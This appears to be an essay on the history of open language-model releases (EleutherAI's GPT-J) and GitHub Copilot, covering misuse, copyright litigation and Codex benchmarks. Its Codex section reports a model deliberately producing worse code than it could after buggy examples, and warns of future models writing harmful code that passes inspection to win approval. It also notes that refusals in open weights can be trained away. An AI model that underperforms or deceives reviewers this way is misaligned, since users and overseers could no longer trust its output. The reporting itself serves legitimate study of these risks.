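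Yudkowsky's point about habits is more serious. He argued that if labs wait until a system is obviously about to become AGI before they stop publishing, nearly everything needed to build it will already be public. Leahy did write that EleutherAI would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", because nobody could know what it might do. That is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, and his post gave no rule for models in between. The figure was only an example, but a group that takes the danger seriously should have a better idea of where to stop.

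### Is withholding a model a form of security?

Leahy compared language models to Photoshop, which people can use to fake pictures. Society coped by learning about fakes rather than banning the software. He thought that keeping models behind a commercial API was largely "security theatre", which cost big companies almost nothing while cheap troll farms and social media algorithms continued to do more harm. Earlier in 2021, he had similarly told VentureBeat that anyone who wanted to spread extremist views would find it cheaper and easier to hire a troll farm.

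He was right that an API does nothing about troll farms. But his slogan, "Security through obscurity is not security", doesn't really fit here. It warns against relying on an attacker not knowing how your system works. OpenAI had published how GPT-3 worked, but kept control over who could use it. Nobody has that control over weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A troll farm also needs staff and someone to pay them, whereas one person can run GPT-J alone.

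Leahy was even more dismissive of Bender and colleagues' first concern, carbon emissions. He called the argument a "red herring" and said that training such a model used much less energy than a single transatlantic flight. Black and colleagues later estimated that developing and training their 20-billion-parameter model emitted about 32 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which they compared to 35 return flights between New York and San Francisco. Those flights are counted per passenger, so Leahy's comparison holds only if he meant the energy used by the whole aircraft.

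### What people did with the models

Researchers did use the models. *TruthfulQA* (Lin et al., 2021) tested GPT-Neo and GPT-J on questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, and found that the larger models were generally less truthful. It also tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, so this kind of work did not strictly require access to the weights. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng et al., 2022) edited GPT-J's weights directly to change thousands of facts the model had learned, which an outsider could not have done through an API.

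Demand for EleutherAI's models was less consistent than the group had hoped. It offered partly trained versions of its 20-billion-parameter model to anyone who asked, so that researchers could study how a model develops during training. In its second retrospective, EleutherAI acknowledged that it had received no serious requests. Pythia, a family of smaller models that the group designed for this purpose and released in December 2022, did better, with two papers citing it within a week. Researchers apparently preferred models built for their experiments to the largest one available.

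The best-known misuse came in June 2022. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist abuse, and used bots to post thousands of messages there. He called the model GPT-4chan. In 2023 a seller on a hacking forum advertised WormGPT, a chatbot without safeguards for writing fraudulent emails, which was reportedly built on GPT-J. How much fraud it caused is unclear. Both were cheap projects by people who would have had trouble training a model from scratch, not by the sort of powerful actor that Leahy thought would do nearly all the damage. OpenAI could have barred either of them from its API.

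But withholding GPT-J would probably not have prevented them for long. By February 2022, according to Black and colleagues, anyone could also download models of 6.7 and 13 billion parameters from Meta's Fairseq project. By the end of that year, the largest public model was as big as GPT-3. So EleutherAI's releases made models of this kind public perhaps half a year early. Withholding them might have caused a longer delay if EleutherAI's example encouraged other developers to release their models, which is possible but hard to show.

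A LessWrong commenter who had interviewed Leahy estimated the good and harm EleutherAI had done, using the harm done by the GPT-3 paper as his unit. His total ranged from 1 unit of harm to about 3.3 units of benefit, though he knew that adding up the ends of his ranges was not a valid way to combine probabilities. He thought publishing the Pile was harmful, and his range for GPT-J ran from 0.4 units of harm to 0.2 of benefit. He attributed nearly all the benefit to the community, where machine-learning researchers met people who worried about alignment, and some of them changed careers. A Discord server without a model to build might have attracted far fewer of them, but that is a reason to have a project, not to release the model publicly.

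On this evidence, releasing GPT-J was defensible. The research was real, the known misuse was limited, and similar models soon appeared anyway. But Leahy was wrong to claim that just about anyone could have built it, and the same argument would justify releasing much more dangerous models.

### How EleutherAI's members changed their views

Before he argued for releasing GPT-J in 2021, Leahy had decided against releasing an earlier model. In 2019 he trained a copy of GPT-2 and planned to release it, but changed his mind after talking with people who objected. In *Addendum*, a follow-up post, he conceded that the copy performed significantly worse than the original, but said this did not affect his main arguments. According to the LessWrong commenter, people from MIRI had persuaded him that a release would set a bad precedent.

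By February 2022 the group was more careful. Black and colleagues, including Leahy and Gao, acknowledged that releasing their 20-billion-parameter model might speed up capabilities research and leave less time to solve alignment. They still thought the benefits were greater, partly because the model was well behind the best ones. But they wrote that this argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release", and urged anyone with a powerful model to think about what to release, how and when. That is a much better rule than waiting for a quadrillion parameters. Later that year, Phang and colleagues also worried that a group working in public can review its big releases but cannot vet every conversation for dangerous ideas.

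Leahy and Black left to run Conjecture, an alignment company that launched in March 2022. EleutherAI's second retrospective jokes that Leahy wanted an organisation where he could legally force employees to keep quiet about "infohazards", information that is dangerous to spread. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He had clearly become much more worried about what people build and publish, but it is less clear that he regretted GPT-J. He took nothing back in his warm farewell statement, which EleutherAI published when it became a non-profit institute, and he joined the institute's board.

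Other members stayed firmly in favour of openness. Nora Belrose, who worked on interpretability at EleutherAI, complained in the same retrospective that too many people in alignment think open models are bad for the world, either because they bring AGI closer or because they might help the wrong people. She strongly disagreed, and said much of her research would have been impossible without EleutherAI's computers and volunteers.

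EleutherAI has since tried to make open models safer to release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. The models kept their general abilities and resisted attempts to restore the dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about it. This is a more promising approach than training a finished model to refuse, since anyone with the weights can usually train the refusals away. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and the method works only for knowledge that developers can identify and leave out. It would not have prevented GPT-4chan, whose creator supplied the abusive posts himself.

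EleutherAI says its models have been downloaded more than 100 million times, and it lists safeguards that survive fine-tuning among its current research. People can now download models far more capable than GPT-J. The mild consequences of the 2021 releases are poor evidence that those models are safe, since GPT-J was fairly harmless mainly because it wasn't very good.

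## What did GitHub Copilot's launch add to the argument?

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, launched a preview of Copilot on 29 June 2021, the same month EleutherAI released GPT-J. GitHub called Copilot an "AI pair programmer". It suggested whole lines or functions as a programmer typed, and worked best in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Ruby and Go. It ran on Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code.

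According to *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), Copilot that August regularly uploaded some of the programmer's code and the cursor position. It returned several possible continuations, each with a confidence score, and offered the highest-scoring one first. The preview had limited places and worked only in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor. GitHub hoped to sell a commercial version later, according to Slashdot's *Mixed Reactions to GitHub's AI-Powered Pair Programmer 'Copilot'*. Like GPT-3 but unlike GPT-J, Copilot was offered as a service, and its owners did not release the model's weights.

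The blogger mjtsai collected early reactions to the tool in *GitHub Copilot* (2021). One tester wrote that Copilot guessed exactly the code he wanted about one time in ten, and that its other guesses were either fairly good or completely off.

### Did Copilot launder open-source code?

The most prominent complaint was about the training data. On 30 June a developer called eevee tweeted that GitHub had admitted training Copilot on a lot of GPL code, and asked how this was not "a form of laundering open source code into commercial works". TechnoLlama's *Is GitHub's Copilot potentially infringing copyright?* reproduces the tweet in full.

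The GNU General Public License (GPL) lets anyone use, change and share a program, but anyone who distributes a modified version must release it under the GPL too, a condition known as copyleft. Other open-source licences, such as the MIT License, let companies use the code in closed products. In *This copilot is stupid and wants to kill me*, Butterick explains that he can't put GPL code into his own MIT-licensed projects, because he would be passing on permissions he never had. If Copilot reproduced GPL code without its licence, a programmer could unknowingly put that code into an MIT-licensed project.

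Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, posted an example on Twitter of Copilot reproducing a famous function from the game *Quake III Arena*, whose code is under the GPL. The function uses a shortcut to estimate one divided by a square root, and Copilot copied it along with the swearing in the original comments. Slashdot reported that Copilot also reproduced the original copyright notice, but DeVault, in *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering*, points out that it attached the wrong licence and credited someone who hadn't written the code. That is arguably worse than no licence, since it would falsely reassure a careful programmer who checked. DeVault also says that the prompt was designed to provoke this output, though he thought someone could do the same by accident.

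To measure how often Copilot copied its training code, GitHub's Albert Ziegler checked 453,780 suggestions and found that 473, or about 0.1 per cent, matched at least 60 words of that code. Most were common passages that Copilot produced near the start of a file, when it had little context. Ziegler suggested that Copilot flag quoted code so users could credit the source or leave the code out.

One match in about 960 suggestions is rare, but a programmer who received 100 suggestions a day would see one roughly every two working weeks. A 60-word test also misses shorter passages and copies with renamed variables. A better objection, from a commenter on TechnoLlama, is that common code isn't necessarily trivial. The GPL encourages people to copy good code, so a difficult and original function can appear in many projects, as the *Quake* function did.

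### The legal argument

Andres Guadamuz, a copyright scholar who writes the blog TechnoLlama, thought Copilot did not break copyright law or the GPL. The licence's conditions apply only to copying that would otherwise need the owner's permission, and he doubted that copying short, common snippets would need it. When commenters showed him the *Quake* example, he replied that even 20 lines were probably too few to infringe copyright.

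Julia Reda, a former member of the European Parliament quoted in mjtsai's *GitHub Copilot and Copyright*, also argued that Copilot did not infringe copyright. She said US law treats collecting text for a machine to read as fair use, as the Google Books case had shown. She thought the snippets were too short to be original enough for protection. She also argued that copyright covers only human creations, so machine-generated code is not a work and cannot be a derivative work. She was astonished that free-software supporters were asking for the broadest possible copyright.

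Reda's last legal point is the weakest, because people can infringe copyright by using a photocopier even though a photocopier is not an author. The comparison with Google Books is also open to challenge, because Copilot generates code. A commenter who said he worked on machine learning argued that a system trained to recognise dogs in photographs does the photographers no harm, but one that generates pictures of dogs can compete with them. Another commenter responded to Reda's astonishment by saying that the Free Software Foundation had always relied on strong copyright to stop people from closing off shared code.

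The complaint was broader than the focus on the GPL made it look. Wheeler (2021), in *It's not just the GPL or protective licenses*, pointed out that practically all open-source licences require attribution, which Copilot did not provide. Guadamuz's point that most projects use more permissive licences therefore addresses only part of the complaint.

DeVault, writing as sircmpwn (2021), noted in *Is GitHub a derivative work of GPL'd software?* that nearly 300 GitHub employees had used Copilot in their daily work. If its suggestions were derivative works, as critics argued, GitHub might have to publish its own source code under a relative of the GPL that also covers online services. DeVault disclosed that he had founded a competitor to GitHub.

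The dispute continued after the preview. The Next Web's *GitHub Copilot works so well because it steals open-source code* (2022) reported that the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, left GitHub over Copilot in mid-2022.

### What the courts have decided

Later that year, a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, with Butterick among their lawyers. The district judge dismissed most of their claims in May 2023, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. After further amendments, three claims remained, two for breach of contract and one under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing or altering copyright information, such as an author's name, on a copy of a work.

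The district judge dismissed the DMCA claim too, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision on 16 September 2026. Judge Eric Miller (2026) wrote in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* that Copilot creates new works that never contained this information, rather than removing it from existing works. The court accepted that the programmers faced enough risk of harm to bring the case, and it noted their examples of "essentially verbatim" copying. But it refused to consider a separate argument about the training because the programmers had forfeited it.

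*Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) welcomed the ruling on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case. A day later, Anthropic cited the decision in its own defence against music publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

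The ruling helps AI companies but doesn't settle the argument between eevee and Reda. None of the three remaining claims was for ordinary copyright infringement, and the appeal did not decide the contract claims. The case still leaves open whether training on GPL code is fair use and whether copying a function breaks its licence.

### How well Codex could program

OpenAI's paper on Codex, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), appeared in July. The largest Codex model had 12 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it further on 159 gigabytes of Python from public GitHub projects. Copilot used a descendant of these early models.

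To test Codex, Chen and colleagues wrote 164 programming problems by hand, which they called HumanEval. They needed new problems because GitHub already had solutions to many existing ones. Each problem gives the start of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model has to write the rest. A solution counts as correct only if it passes a set of tests, about eight per problem on average. This is better than comparing the answer with a reference solution, since two different programs can both be right.

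Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each, while a GPT-3 model of the same size solved none. EleutherAI's free model, GPT-J, solved 11.4 per cent. Training data mattered far more here than size. GPT-J did better than a GPT-3 model twice its size, probably because code made up 8 per cent of its training data. But it only matched a Codex model a twentieth of its size.

More attempts helped a great deal. Chen and colleagues generated 200 solutions to each problem, counted the correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random selection would include at least one. With *n* solutions, *c* of them correct, and a selection of *k*, the formula is:

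pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, so the fraction is the chance of choosing only wrong solutions. If 20 of the 200 are correct, a single attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds about 66 per cent of the time. Codex solved 70.2 per cent of the HumanEval problems when it had 100 attempts at each. This figure overstates how useful Codex is as an assistant, because a programmer using Copilot usually has no ready-made tests to pick out the solution that works.

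Codex was still weak at programming. Chen and colleagues expected a good student finishing an introductory course to solve more of the problems than Codex did. When they asked it for several simple operations in a row, such as making text lowercase and then removing every third letter, each extra operation cut the success rate by a factor of two or three.

### Worse code than it could write

The paper's experiment on bugs is the part closest to the alignment community's concerns. Chen and colleagues wrote solutions to 30 of the problems, adding subtle bugs of the kind programmers often make. They then gave Codex other problems to solve, each preceded by three worked examples. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained bugs than when they were correct, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

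The researchers called this misalignment rather than a lack of skill because the model solved more of the same problems after correct examples than after buggy ones. The user wanted working code, but OpenAI had trained Codex to continue code the way its training data would, and careless code tends to come with more careless code.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", the paper on Codex, bases its definition of alignment partly on a 2018 Alignment Forum post by Paul Christiano, which calls a model aligned if it intends to do what the user wants. Because it is unclear whether a model like Codex intends anything, the paper replaces intent with two conditions that researchers could try to test. A model is misaligned if it gives a worse answer even though it can give a better one and can tell which answer the user wants. A model that cannot do the task is incompetent rather than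 misaligned.

The evidence for the first condition is good. For the second, Chen and colleagues assumed that a little more training would easily teach Codex to recognise the instruction to write correct code. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't show it. They also considered whether strange examples had simply confused the model, but thought this unlikely because GitHub contains plenty of code with similar bugs.

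The harm was small, but the paper predicted that the problem would get worse as models improved. It warned that a much more capable model, trained to win users' approval, might write code that looks good even on careful inspection but does something harmful. The Alignment Research Center described a similar problem that December, using the example of a diamond in a vault. The paper's suggested remedies included training on human feedback, although this could also reward code that merely looks right. The paper acknowledged that aligning a model on tasks too hard for people to judge was still unsolved.

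The paper also shows how closely these groups were connected. Four of its authors, including Dario Amodei, did the work at OpenAI but had moved to Anthropic by the time it appeared.

### Insecure suggestions

Pearce and colleagues tested a more immediate danger, insecure code. They started from a list of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness and wrote short, unfinished programs in which an obvious completion might introduce one. For example, a shopping-list program might ask how many items to store and then reserve that much memory without checking that the number is sensible. They wrote 89 scenarios, mostly in Python and C, with some in Verilog, a chip-design language.

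Researchers asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each scenario and threw out those with errors that stopped them from running. This left 1,689 programs, which they checked with GitHub's own security scanner and by hand. About 40 per cent were vulnerable.

Pearce and colleagues chose situations where a mistake was likely, so their figure of 40 per cent can't be applied to Copilot's everyday suggestions. They also didn't give human programmers the same test, so we can't tell from the study whether Copilot was worse than the people using it. But the study is good evidence that programmers needed to check its suggestions. Much as in the bug experiment, the cause was that Copilot offered the most likely continuation, which is often not the safest.

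*The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) reports that later versions of Copilot did better but still produced insecure code. One study it reviews found security problems in 24.5 per cent of the JavaScript snippets Copilot had written in actual GitHub projects.

### Would automated programming speed up AI research?

The public reactions that mjtsai and Slashdot collected were mostly about copyright, jobs and bad code, and had little to do with AI risk. Patrick McKenzie, a software writer, expected Copilot to save junior programmers time without reducing demand for them. Another commenter predicted that it would move power from programmers to the owners of capital. On Slashdot, one person hoped that people might soon tell a program to improve its own code and make itself smarter, while another found automated programming "still unimaginable". These reactions come from places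 where programmers talked to each other, so they are a poor guide to what alignment researchers thought.

People worried about AI risk saw the Slashdot commenter's hope as a reason for concern. AI research involves a lot of programming. If AI can do it, research may go faster and produce better AI, which can then do more of the research. That could leave less time to solve alignment.

Copilot was a very small step in that direction. Chen and colleagues wrote that its effect would be limited, partly because engineers don't spend all day writing code. If a researcher spends a third of her time writing code, a tool that did all of it instantly would make her only one and a half times as fast. This limit matters much less if AI can also choose the experiments, run them and interpret the results.

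Codex's scores also fit the view of gradual progress that Christiano defended against Yudkowsky that September. The smallest Codex model solved 2 per cent of HumanEval and the largest 28.8 per cent, and scores rose fairly smoothly in between. By 2024 an openly available model could solve 67.8 per cent in one attempt, according to *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024). AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so the Slashdot commenter who found automated programming unimaginable was proved wrong within about five years.

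Copilot's launch is a point in Christiano's favour, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because coding assistants could improve steadily for years before the sudden jump he expected at AGI.
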